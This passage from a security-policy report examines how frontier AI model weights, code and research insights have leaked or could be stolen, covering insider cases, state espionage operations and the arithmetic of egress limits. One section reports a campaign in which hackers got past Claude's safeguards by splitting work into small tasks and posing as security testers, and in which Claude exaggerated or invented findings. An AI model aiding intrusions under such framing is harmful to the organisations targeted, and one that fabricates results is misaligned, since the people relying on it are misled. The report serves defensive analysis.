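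These are probably the one or two leaks that RAND had in mind when it counted leading models that had leaked and could not be recovered. They show how a thief can get weights without breaking into the developer's servers. A developer that gives its weights to a customer, a cloud company or an outside tester depends on that organisation's staff and security as well as its own. A state intelligence service would look for the least secure holder of a copy, and bribing one employee there might cost much less than attacking the developer.

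But the LLaMA and Miqu leaks are poor evidence about a model whose developer keeps all the copies on its own tightly controlled systems. Meta and Mistral had deliberately accepted the risk of wider access. We can learn almost nothing from the leaks about how hard it would have been to take the weights from either company directly.

### An intruder in OpenAI's forum

In early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed the company's latest technologies and stole details of their design. No one has reported that an employee was responsible. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports* (2024), the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models. That account came from two unnamed people who spoke to the New York Times. In a later statement to TechRepublic, OpenAI confirmed an incident and said it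 had fixed the underlying problem. Vumetric's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (2024) reproduces the statement.

Staff discussions can contain algorithmic insights, even though they are neither weights nor conventional design documents. For example, an engineer's explanation of why a training run failed might give a rival information that no formal specification includes. No public account describes the stolen conversations in enough detail to show whether they contained anything this useful.

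OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) links that decision to the fact that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also did not tell law enforcement, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*. Verdict reports that they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but without a police investigation, it is possible that no one outside the company ever checked this belief.

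If it was correct, the intruder probably belonged in OC1 or OC2, the RAND classes for individuals working alone. The forum would then have fallen short of SL2, which is well below what RAND thinks a company needs to stop a state. The models may have been much better protected than the forum, or the hacker may never have tried to reach them, so the breach doesn't show that they were equally exposed. It is better evidence that a state could have stolen OpenAI's ideas in 2023 than that it could have stolen GPT-4.

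### Source code lost in 2026

In March 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accidentally leaked source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. Its staff had included an internal debugging file in a routine update and sent the update to a public registry from which developers download software. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the file exposed the tool's full architecture, unreleased features and internal data on model performance. It was the second such leak in just over a year.

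Anthropic confirmed the loss to Fortune (2026) and attributed it to "human error, not a security breach". The code filled roughly 1,900 files. Days earlier, Fortune had reported that the company had left nearly 3,000 other files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of its then-unreleased Mythos model.

Claude Code is software that sends requests to a model and acts on the answers. Its source code might help a competitor build a better programming tool, but it doesn't contain Claude's weights. The leak shows that a frontier developer can publish valuable code by mistake. Anthropic could have made that mistake in its release process while guarding its weights very well.

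Mistral's loss in May 2026 did involve attackers, although its extent is uncertain. Apostol reports in *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* that a hacking group called TeamPCP claimed to have about 5 gigabytes of data from 450 of Mistral's internal code repositories. Mistral at first acknowledged only that an attack on TanStack had affected it. This was a supply chain attack, in which hackers tamper with software to reach the companies that use it.

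Mistral later confirmed that attackers had compromised a system for managing its code and had briefly contaminated some of the software packages it distributes. According to a vendor's summary, Rankiteo's *Mistral AI*, the company said the attackers had not affected its core systems or research environments. Mistral did not confirm what data they took. OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) treats the theft of all 450 repositories as fact and says the attackers also took training data, but that entry is an AI-generated summary in an incident database.

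TeamPCP threatened to release the files if nobody bought them. Its stated motive was money, and the accounts of the breach do not attribute it to a state.

### How a theft becomes a public case

A theft can stay secret if nobody notices it, or if everyone who notices has a reason to keep quiet. Public insider cases therefore over-represent people who left traces on their employers' systems. Ding uploaded hundreds of files from his company laptop. Li allegedly deleted logs, but xAI still had records from its security software. Google's internal systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity. A researcher who memorised a training method and explained it to a foreign official would have left no comparable record.

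Other losses became public because the people responsible wanted attention. Whoever posted LLaMA and Miqu wanted others to download them, and TeamPCP wanted a buyer. An intelligence service has no need to advertise a theft for either reason.

Companies also decide which thefts to report, and their interests can influence the choice. Google went to law enforcement about the Ghandali case, and xAI went to court. OpenAI did neither after the breach of its forum, so the public knows about it only because two people spoke to a newspaper. OpenAI accused xAI of suing to generate bad publicity for a competitor. xAI could not have expected that benefit from announcing a theft by an unknown foreign hacker. Reporting a theft may also reveal weak security to customers and investors.

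Even a reported theft can stay hidden from the public for years. Google cut off Samaneh Ghandali's access in August 2023, but the indictment became public only in February 2026. Any list of public cases will therefore miss thefts that investigators already know about.

Google may appear in two prosecutions because it searches its logs more carefully or calls the FBI more readily than other developers, rather than because its security is worse. A company with poor monitoring might have no public cases at all, so the known cases give no basis for estimating how many others exist.

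| Case | What left | Route | How it came to light | State role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xuechen Li and xAI, 2025 | Grok source code, according to xAI | Alleged upload from a work laptop to personal accounts | xAI's routine log review, 17 days after the upload | None alleged |
| Samaneh Ghandali, Soroor Ghandali and Mohammadjavad Khosravi, charged in 2026 | Hundreds of files, including secrets about Google's phone processor, according to prosecutors | Alleged transfers to personal devices, communications platforms and one another's work devices | Google's internal security systems in August 2023 | Alleged transfer to Iran, but no announced charge of economic espionage |
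| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Model weights | Posting on 4chan, presumably from an approved user's copy | The posting itself | None alleged |
| Mistral's "Miqu", 2024 | Quantised model weights | Posting by a customer's employee, according to Mistral | The posting, then confirmation by Mistral's chief executive | None alleged |
| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | Details from staff discussions | Intrusion by an outside hacker | Two unnamed people told a newspaper in 2024 | None alleged; executives believed there was none |
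| Anthropic's Claude Code, 2026 | Source code for a programming tool | Accidental inclusion in a public update | The public release, then confirmation by Anthropic | None; the company blamed human error |
| Mistral's code repositories, 2026 | Source code, according to the hackers | Compromised code management system | The hackers' offer to sell the data | None alleged |

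## State intelligence operations on record

No state theft from an AI developer has been proven, so the best evidence of what an intelligence service can do comes from operations against other targets, which courts, prosecutors and official reviewers have described in detail. A Chinese intelligence officer tried to recruit engineers in the aircraft industry, and hackers whom investigators link to the Chinese state broke into Microsoft's cloud and into firms that manage other companies' computers.

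### An intelligence officer and an aircraft engineer

In 2003, Xu Yanjun joined China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), which runs the country's foreign intelligence operations. He rose to deputy division director in its Jiangsu provincial branch, where his job was to obtain foreign aviation technology. He later became the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes*. *United States v. Xu* (2024), the Sixth Circuit's appeal judgment, describes how he worked.

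From 2013, Xu and his colleagues invited specialists at foreign aviation companies to give talks in China, and paid their travel costs and a fee. They generally chose people with connections to China. The targets worked for Honeywell, Boeing and the French engine maker Safran, among others. Before a visit, Xu met Chinese aviation experts from state-owned companies or the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics and told them what technology he was after. The experts met the visitor, then judged what the information was worth and what to ask for next. Xu often went by the name Qu Hui and claimed to be a director of a provincial science association.

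In March 2017 a man calling himself Chen Feng wrote on LinkedIn to David Zheng, who specialised in composite fan blades for jet engines at GE Aviation. Chen said he ran the Nanjing university's international exchange office and invited Zheng to speak there. Zheng agreed to speak in May, during a family visit. He warned Chen that he could not share GE's proprietary information, but he didn't tell GE about the invitation. Before leaving, he copied five export-controlled GE training documents to his personal computer without permission. In China, Chen introduced him to Xu, who was using the name "Qu Hui". After the talk Chen gave Zheng $3,500, which Zheng understood to be Xu's money, and Xu told him he was welcome to come back.

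The FBI began investigating the trip and interviewed Zheng that November. He agreed to cooperate and, at the FBI's direction, wrote to Chen and Xu offering another exchange. When Zheng said that GE was sending him to Europe and he could not travel to China, Xu agreed to meet him there. Xu asked him to bring his work computer and to copy its files to a separate drive before the trip. Xu suggested meeting at a coffee shop so that other GE employees wouldn't see them together.

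Xu had also asked Zheng for a directory of every file on his computer, sent him a list of "domestic requirements" and warned him not to send sensitive material from his GE email account. James Olson, a former head of CIA counterintelligence, testified for the prosecution that one of Xu's emails was consistent with the requirements technical experts pass to an intelligence service.

Belgian police arrested Xu and an MSS colleague in April 2018, at the FBI's request. Xu was carrying blank memory cards, an empty hard drive and $7,000 in envelopes. Someone remotely wiped one of the two men's four phones soon after the arrest, but on the phones they could read, agents found documents and messages about Xu's intelligence work. They also recovered photographs of Zheng's family and a photograph of a handwritten note with detailed questions about GE's fan blades.

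A jury convicted Xu on all four counts in November 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison in November 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Every count was for an attempt or a conspiracy. Xu made his boldest requests to a man who was already working for the FBI, so the case doesn't show whether he would have got the fan-blade secrets from a willing source.

The approach to Zheng had lasted about eight months when the FBI interviewed him, and the wider programme had run for more than four years. The Sixth Circuit did not explain how the FBI learned of Zheng's trip. He had hidden the invitation from GE, and nothing in the court's account suggests that GE's own monitoring uncovered the trip.

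### What the service added

Zheng and Linwei Ding both began by copying their employers' documents, without permission, to places they controlled. The cases differed in who else was involved, but a company looking only at its logs might not have been able to tell the two apart.

Ding chose Google's files himself and looked for customers afterwards, whereas Xu knew what he wanted from the start and had experts ready to assess whatever he obtained. This difference matters a great deal for algorithmic insights, because a researcher answering a few precise questions about how a laboratory trains its models could reveal more than thousands of pages chosen by someone guessing at their value.

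Xu was also more patient than Ding. His team started by paying Zheng to give a talk and waited months before asking for his work computer, while Ding made his first upload in the same month he first spoke to his future employer. Xu and his colleagues used false names, cover jobs and code names in their messages, whereas Ding advertised his plans to investors in Beijing. But Xu also made mistakes. He travelled to Belgium with evidence of his real job, to meet a source he should perhaps have stopped trusting.

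The MSS also had a customer from the start, whereas Ding had only prospective ones. The Chinese government had made its aircraft industry a priority, and prosecutors presented evidence that it used the MSS to help state-owned companies catch up.

An intelligence service can choose its insider. Ding had no known access to model weights, but a service that wanted them could look for an employee who already worked with them, just as Xu's team approached an engineer who specialised in the technology they wanted. The access of one self-directed thief is therefore a poor guide to what a recruited insider could reach.

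None of this required a large operation. Xu's known helpers were a handful of MSS officers and academics, and the money he paid or carried for Zheng came to $10,500. The trial judge put the loss Xu intended to cause GE at about $50 million, cautiously assuming that a Chinese rival would take 1% of the market for one year. States don't use all their resources on every target. The visible part of Xu's work was far smaller than RAND's OC4 class, which has 100 people and $10 million, although he had a state's legal protection and could call on its experts.

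### The key to Microsoft's email

In May and June 2023, hackers read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals through Microsoft's cloud. Their victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The official investigation, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), attributes the operation to Storm-0558, a group that multiple sources link to the Chinese government. The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

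They got in with a stolen signing key. A cloud provider uses such a key to sign the digital tokens that prove a user's identity, so anyone who holds the key can forge them. Microsoft had created this one in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its software meant that tokens signed with it also opened business and government mailboxes. Together, the key and the flaw let the group read almost any account on Microsoft's Exchange Online service, anywhere in the world.

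Nine months after discovering the intrusion, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. It had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including a quantum computer able to break the encryption and theft by an insider. In September 2023 it said the key had most probably leaked in a file that a computer saved when it crashed. It soon realised it had no evidence that such a file contained the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024.

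Microsoft suspects a connection between the 2023 theft and an earlier intrusion by the same group. It had bought a networking company in 2020 and given one of that company's engineers access to Microsoft's corporate network, without discovering that hackers had already compromised the engineer's device. The group used that access between April and August 2021 to look for documents about how Microsoft manages identities. Microsoft has no direct evidence that the group found the key there. An internal investigation found no sign that a malicious insider was involved in the theft.

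The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced its consumer keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after the process was linked to a major outage. It had no system to warn staff about old keys still in use, and it lacked security controls that other cloud companies had.

The State Department noticed the theft on 15 June, a month after the first known access. Its analysts had written their own alert for unusual access to mailboxes, using a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. Few other victims, if any, had bought that licence. Microsoft took another ten days after the State Department's report to realise that someone was forging tokens. The thefts may have begun before the first known access, but no one can establish this because the standard practice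 was to keep logs for only 30 days.

The theft of Microsoft's signing key is perhaps the closest case on record to the theft of a model's weights, because the key was among Microsoft's most sensitive secrets. The hackers exposed themselves to detection by using the key, since every forged token opened a mailbox that somebody else might be monitoring. But a state that had copied a model could run it on its own computers without leaving any trace in the developer's logs, so a developer that missed the copying might never get another chance to detect the theft.

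The theft of Microsoft's key shows that a very large technology company can fail to protect one of its most important secrets from a state. It is weaker evidence about a developer with good security, because Microsoft kept an outdated key in service with poor controls around it, and the hackers also needed a separate software flaw to use it as they did.

The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that Google linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the hackers behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies, and to the 2011 theft of secrets from the security company RSA. RSA's customers used those secrets to generate login codes for tens of millions of people. In those earlier attacks, the hackers tried to find out where companies kept the source code for their login systems, which engineers worked on it and how they managed their keys. An intelligence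 service interested in model weights could similarly research the engineers who store and move them.

Almost as soon as Microsoft disabled the key, it saw the group send deceptive emails to try to get back into the same mailboxes. In a separate incident, which Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, another state's hackers got into its corporate email, internal systems and source code repositories.

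### Twelve years of APT10

The largest volumes appear in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Zhu Hua* (2018), an indictment of two Chinese hackers, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. Prosecutors alleged that the two men belonged to a group known as APT10, worked for a company in Tianjin and acted in association with the local MSS bureau. The group's members allegedly worked in an office and mostly hacked during Chinese business hours. A grand jury approved these allegations, but they are not a court's findings.

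Prosecutors described two campaigns. In the first, which began around 2006, the group allegedly broke into about 90 computers at US companies and government agencies and took hundreds of gigabytes of sensitive data. It got in by sending employees emails that seemed to come from business contacts. There were more than 45 victims, including aviation, satellite and computer processor companies, two NASA centres and a national laboratory. The group also allegedly took the personal details of more than 100,000 US Navy personnel.

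The second campaign began by 2014 and targeted managed service providers, companies that run computer systems for other businesses. Once inside a provider, the hackers could use its staff's credentials to enter its clients' networks. One provider with offices in New York gave them access to clients in at least 12 countries, according to the indictment. They allegedly moved stolen files through other compromised networks before sending them out, and usually deleted their copies from the victims' machines. This made it hard for investigators to tell which files the group had taken.

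A state could try the same route into an AI developer, through a cloud provider or contractor. Whether it could reach the weights that way depends on what the provider or contractor can access.

Outsiders exposed the group twice without stopping it. InfraGard, a partnership between the FBI and US businesses, published a list of the group's internet domains in February 2007, about a year into the first campaign. A private security company did the same in April 2017, about three years into the second. Prosecutors alleged that the group abandoned the domains after the first report, and moved to new domains and new versions of its malware after the second. The indictment does not give the date each victim learned of its breach, so the public reports are only a rough guide to how long the thefts went unnoticed. They are better evidence that the group persisted after being exposed, which suggests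 that a company that finds and removes a state's hackers should expect them to return.

### Proving who was behind a theft

Prosecutors could prove Xu's connection to the Chinese state because he was an intelligence officer, the FBI controlled his source and police seized his phones. They rarely have all three. The Next Web notes that in Ding's case, the charges that depended on a link to the state failed only after the jury had convicted him.

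The prosecution of Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned metals company, lasted much longer and never reached a verdict. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* gives the history. US prosecutors alleged that Chinese officials in the early 1990s wanted a better way to make titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint and plastics, and enlisted Walter Liew, an engineer in California, to get it. Liew recruited employees of the chemical company DuPont to steal its process, according to the indictment, and signed contracts worth about $28 million with Pangang companies between 1998 and 2011. A court convicted him of economic espionage in 2014 and sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

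If the allegations are right, Liew, unlike Ding, had a state-owned company paying him for the stolen technology. He did not need an intelligence officer to direct him. State-backed theft can therefore look like an ordinary commercial contract, and the most revealing evidence may be in company offices in China.

Prosecutors charged Pangang and three subsidiaries in 2012, the first time they had used the economic espionage law against a company owned by the Chinese government. The companies spent years disputing whether prosecutors had properly served them with the charges, and also claimed the immunity from prosecution that foreign states have. The appeal court rejected the immunity claim in 2021 and again in April 2025. The National Law Review's *Paint It White* (2025) describes the second ruling. The 2021 ruling relied partly on the difference between the Economic Espionage Act, which covers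 any body that a foreign government substantially owns or controls, and the immunity law, which requires direct majority ownership. A company can therefore fall under the first law without qualifying for immunity under the second.

The trial began on 7 July 2026. On 13 July, prosecutors dropped the charges for good, and the judge agreed the same day. Quinn Emanuel (2026), the law firm that defended Pangang, says this came after three days of trial. Prosecutors gave no reason. David Ryan, a lawyer quoted in Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ’s Midtrial Dismissal* (2026), called it "highly unusual" for the government to give up once a case has reached a jury. He also commented on the government's late disclosure, but no public explanation confirms that this ended the case.

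The dismissal leaves Liew's conviction in place and does not settle whether the companies knowingly bought stolen secrets. Prosecutors had a convicted middleman and a named state-owned customer, but in 15 years they did not get a verdict on the customer. This shows how little we can infer from the small number of thefts that courts have attributed to states.

### An espionage campaign run largely by an AI model

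The operations described so far needed skilled people to do most of the work, but in September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign in which its Claude model did much of it. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful.

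According to Anthropic, Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting through stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as breaking into a system or taking data out of it. The hackers got around the model's safeguards by dividing the work into small tasks and claiming to be running legitimate security tests. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results.

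Several security specialists criticized the report. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes one consultant who called it "90% Flex 10% Value" because Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would help others find the same hackers. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports similar criticism from the researcher Kevin Beaumont, who added that the hackers used only off-the-shelf techniques. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders could not tell which tasks the model had actually sped up. Anthropic replied that it had shared the traces privately with other companies and researchers.

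Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American company's model, since the company could watch what it was doing. She speculated that the hackers might have wanted publicity. Anthropic was indeed able to catch this campaign because it ran on Anthropic's own service, an opportunity an AI company would not have if a state used its own model.

The criticism weakens the 80 to 90% figure. Nobody outside Anthropic has been able to check it, and the company has a commercial interest in showing how capable its models are. The attribution to China also depends partly on evidence that Anthropic has not released. But the main claim, that a model can do much of the routine work of an intrusion, doesn't depend on the exact percentage.

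Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people. If people supplied only 10 to 20% of the effort, one or two could have kept the campaign going. This excludes the work of building the software that directed the model, which people had to do and which Klein called the hardest part. But the attackers can reuse that software, so the effort per target falls with each new attack.

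RAND's OC3 syndicate also has ten people. A team of that size with good AI tools might now do work that RAND expected of a much larger one. A model can speed up searching, writing code and reading stolen files, but it can't intercept communications or protect the team from arrest the way a state can. An intelligence service that already employs hundreds of skilled hackers may gain mainly by attacking more companies at once and returning to each of them more often.

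Later evidence suggests that the method has spread. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that every class of attacker it investigated between December 2025 and August 2026 used a similar approach. One group, which Anthropic describes as consistent with Russian state espionage, took hundreds of gigabytes from targets including drone manufacturers and government bodies. The group's tools automatically rewrote malicious software whenever security products began to recognise it. A separate Chinese-speaking group targeted roughly 50 organisations, and at least two of its members were undergraduates. These are again Anthropic's own findings, and it chose to publish the most notable cases.

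### The distance from a frontier model

These groups mostly took material that people used every day, such as email and engineering documents. Employees need to open these files, so a hacker who takes over an employee's account usually can too. An AI developer's design documents, and many of its researchers' notes on their methods, are exposed in much the same way. The state operations are therefore strong evidence that a capable intelligence service could steal documents and some algorithmic insights from a frontier developer. Very few people need to copy weights, however, so a developer can restrict them much more tightly if it is willing to accept the inconvenience.

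No case on record involves a target that was both closely guarded and very large. Microsoft's signing key was supposed to be closely guarded, but a key is tiny. APT10 allegedly stole hundreds of gigabytes in its first campaign, but from about 90 computers, an average of between 1 and 11 gigabytes each. A leading model may take up several terabytes, in which case the whole campaign yielded less data than one model contains.

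In 2026, criminals who used Claude stole over a terabyte of data from a technology provider and posted it online to demand a ransom, according to Anthropic. A state intelligence service could presumably do the same to a similar company. Nothing in the account suggests that the provider limited how much data could leave its systems, as a developer can do for the machines that hold its model weights.

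The closest thing to an attack on a frontier model in these accounts also came from criminals. A Russian-speaking group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to access an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes to the model and all of them failed, but it stole customers' credentials from at least one AI vendor. The group sought access to the model, not a copy of its weights, and the account comes from the company whose defences held. An intelligence service with years to work and an employee on the inside would be much harder to stop.

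## What size and form mean for a thief

The weights of a frontier model take up far more space than the documents Linwei Ding copied, while an algorithmic insight may take up almost none. Because weights are so large, a developer can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves its systems, but this limit does very little to protect documents or ideas.

### From parameters to terabytes

The size of a weights file is the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) multiplied by the number of bytes that store each one. Mistral Large 4, a model released on 5 November 2026 whose weights are publicly available, has 1.05 trillion parameters (Mistral, 2026). At two bytes each, they take up about 2.1 terabytes, or 2,100 gigabytes. The model uses only 52 billion of them for any one token, but the selection changes from token to token, so a thief would still need the whole file.

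Developers often store each parameter in two bytes, but they also use other formats. Mistral (2024) estimates that its older Large 2 model, with 123 billion parameters, needs about 297 gigabytes of chip memory at two bytes per parameter and 75 gigabytes at half a byte. The weights alone take up 246 and about 62 gigabytes, respectively, and the rest is presumably working memory. Storing parameters less precisely leaves a developer with a smaller file to protect, but it usually makes the model less accurate.

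OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their closed models, so this section uses Mistral Large 4 as a rough substitute. RAND (2024) assumed that frontier model weights reach terabytes and would grow substantially, but its figure for GPT-4 came from an outside estimate. A closed model could be several times larger or smaller than Mistral Large 4's 2.1 terabytes, and would take proportionally more or less time to copy.

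Prosecutors counted about 14,000 pages in Ding's uploads. At 100 kilobytes per page, a reasonable allowance for text with some diagrams, they would total 1.4 gigabytes. The weights of Mistral Large 4 would be 1,500 times larger than that, and still 150 times larger if each page took up a megabyte.

Ding pasted material into a notes application and spread his uploads over about a year. At the same average rate, uploading 2.1 terabytes would have taken him about 1,500 years, so we can learn little from his method about moving a file of this size.

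### What an egress limit does

There are eight bits in a byte, so 2.1 terabytes is 16.8 trillion bits. At one gigabit (a billion bits) a second, the transfer takes 16,800 seconds, or about 4.7 hours, so a thief could finish it overnight, before the staff came back.

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a system in a given time. If the developer sets a limit of 50 gigabytes a day, the same transfer takes 42 days. The table compares this with smaller thefts, assuming the developer spreads the limit evenly over the day.

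| What the thief copies | Size | Time at one gigabit a second | Time at 50 gigabytes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page describing a training method | 100 kilobytes | Less than a thousandth of a second | About 0.2 seconds |
| 14,000 pages of design documents | 1.4 gigabytes | 11 seconds | 40 minutes |
| Weights with 1.05 trillion parameters | 2.1 terabytes | 4.7 hours | 42 days |

A slow transfer gives the developer more chances to notice it. Suppose the security team has a 5% chance of detecting the theft on any given day, independent of other days. Its chance of catching the thief would be below 0.2% during the 40 minutes that the documents take, about 1% for a transfer that takes 4.7 hours, and 88% for one that takes 42 days.

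In practice the days are not independent, as Google's failure to notice Ding's uploads for a year suggests. If a company's monitoring can't recognise a theft on the first day, it may do no better on the forty-second. An egress limit partly solves this problem, because a thief who tries to exceed it creates unusual traffic that software can detect and block. Anthropic has put preliminary limits of this kind around its weights and expects eventually to make them so low that a thief would struggle to finish before the company noticed.

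The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about limits on the output of systems that can access the weights. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to reconcile with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. Who is right probably depends partly on what the system produces. Fifty gigabytes holds about 8 billion English words, at six bytes a word, which is a lot of text for one system to send out in a day. Images and video need far more space. The developer also has to move the weights itself when it opens a new data centre or changes cloud provider, so it needs exceptions to the limit, and a thief could try to use one of them.

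An egress limit protects only the routes it covers. An ordinary portable drive can hold more than 2.1 terabytes, so a limit on network traffic won't stop somebody who can connect a drive to the right machine and walk out with it. The limit also doesn't protect copies held elsewhere. Mistral lost Miqu through a customer, which no limit on Mistral's own servers would have prevented. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own computers, although this was becoming less common. A developer that does so falls short even of SL2, because RAND's benchmark for that level requires weights to be stored only on servers.

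RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities for running models, which give an idea of what it would take to cover every route. They would divide their systems into strictly separated parts, some connected by one-way data links, and would have limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND thinks developers could build them today with proven technology, but recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the restrictions make them impractical for general use. Most commercial models will therefore probably run in facilities that leave more routes open to a thief.

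*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that a thief could compress weights enough to weaken the protection their size gives, although the main tests used small open models. The 42-day figure is therefore better read as an upper estimate for a model of this size than as a forecast.

### Why size does not protect an idea

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list six characteristics of an algorithmic insight that matter for its security. Complexity, access, medium and observability affect how easily it can leak, while transferability and shelf life affect how much a thief would want it.

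| Characteristic | What a developer would ask | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity and size | How much information does the insight contain? | A tuning trick that takes a few sentences to explain, or a training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access | Who needs to know it to do their job? | A small research team, or all the engineers who apply the method |
| Medium and location | Where does it exist? | Source code, slides for executives, design documents or a researcher's memory |
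| Observability | Can outsiders infer it from the finished system? | A subtle training trick may leave no sign, but anyone can see that a model reasons before it answers |
| Transferability | Does it work on other models and hardware? | A way to improve almost any language model, or a technique for one type of chip |
| Shelf life | How long will it be before others find it, or something better? | A few weeks, or several years |

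Size protects an insight much less than it protects weights, even when the insight is complicated. A training pipeline of 50,000 lines, at 40 bytes a line, would take up 2 megabytes, about a millionth of the size of the weights. Under a limit of 50 gigabytes a day, a thief could send it out in less than four seconds. Larger and more complex insights are harder to steal, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say, because few people could memorise them or explain them in conversation, but this doesn't protect them from someone who can copy the code.

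Some of the most valuable insights are also among the shortest. Participants in the RAND workshop said that the attention mechanism in the transformer, the architecture behind most of today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. RAND also gives the example of the 2022 "Chinchilla" result, in which DeepMind researchers found that developers with a fixed amount of computing power had been making their models too large and training them on too little data. A competent engineer could understand the main point from that sentence alone.

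The sentence would have been worth stealing because of the work behind it. Researchers have many plausible ideas for improving training, and testing them at scale is expensive. A thief who learned that DeepMind had already tested this one could have skipped many of the experiments. They would still have had to work out the right balance for their own models, so a thief with notes or code would have been better off than one with only the headline result.

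Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to protect, so a developer can't assume that its most important ideas will also be the hardest to steal. They also point out that a thief can learn some insights from a brief conversation or by looking at someone's screen. An egress limit doesn't prevent either kind of theft.

Weights are also easier to restrict than training methods because of how people work with them. RAND notes that most people who use a model's weights don't need to read the whole file. An engineer can test a model or measure its speed through software that doesn't let them copy the weights. An engineer who applies a training method, however, has to understand at least part of it. The developer can limit how many people learn the method, but can't take back what they have learned.

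### What each theft is worth

A thief can use stolen weights almost immediately. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters and can run on a single server with high-end AI chips if the parameters are stored in a compact format, according to Mistral (2025). Serving millions of customers would take many such servers, but a thief who wanted the model for a small team of hackers or analysts might need only one, which would cost far less than training a comparable model.

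Stolen weights also become outdated. Mistral deprecated Large 3 on 31 October 2026, less than 11 months after its release, and now directs new users to Large 4. A stolen copy of an old model would work as well as it did on the day of the theft, but everyone else would have access to better models. How much this matters depends on what the thief wants. A company hoping to compete with the original developer would soon need a newer model, but an intelligence service that wanted help with a particular task, such as finding flaws in software, could keep using the old one for as long as it was good enough.

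Stolen weights may lose their value very quickly for a thief trying to keep up with the frontier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that developers have been increasing the computing power they use to train frontier models roughly fivefold a year, and that better methods add a threefold annual gain. Together, these trends raise effective computing power, which counts better methods as if they were extra hardware, about fifteenfold a year. If these trends continue, a thief would have to steal new weights every year or so and face the developer's defences again each time.

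An insight can help with many later models. A method that halves the computing power needed for training would save $50 million on a planned $100 million training run, and about half the cost of each run after that, until other researchers found the method or something better. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that some insights are, in certain respects, strategically more valuable than any single model. That seems right for a state whose companies already have chips, data and skilled researchers, but the weights would be more valuable to a state or group without those resources.

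The Chinese AI company DeepSeek illustrates how much an insight depends on these other resources. RAND cites its V3 and R1 models as evidence that good methods can make up for a lack of hardware, since they came close to leading American models on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. RAND does not suggest that DeepSeek stole its methods. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for V3's final training run, but that figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Outside analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Even a company with very efficient methods may therefore need hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of equipment to develop and use them.

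A thief could use some insights without a large data centre. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that methods for improving a model after its main training, or for getting better answers from it while it runs, are often cheap to apply. A small team could use them on a model whose weights are already public, such as one of Mistral's. As public models become more capable, a thief could do more with such insights.

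Infrastructure documents like Ding's usually take the longest to become useful, because a thief needs engineers, a manufacturer and thousands of chips to build a computer before training anything on it. By then, Google might be using a newer generation of hardware.

Like a training method, the documents could still have been valuable to the right recipient. A large company already designing its own AI chips might have used them within days to choose between two designs. Zhisuan could not have benefited in this way.

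Stealing documents is more like stealing insights than stealing weights. Documents and insights are both small enough to take out through the channels employees use every day, and many employees need to read or understand them to do their jobs. A thief needs engineers, and often a lot of hardware, to make much direct use of either. A developer can store its weights on a few machines and make them slow to remove, but it can't do the same with its internal documents or with what its researchers know.

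Insights are the harder of the two to protect, because an employee can pass one on without copying a file.

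## Expert ratings of attackers and defences

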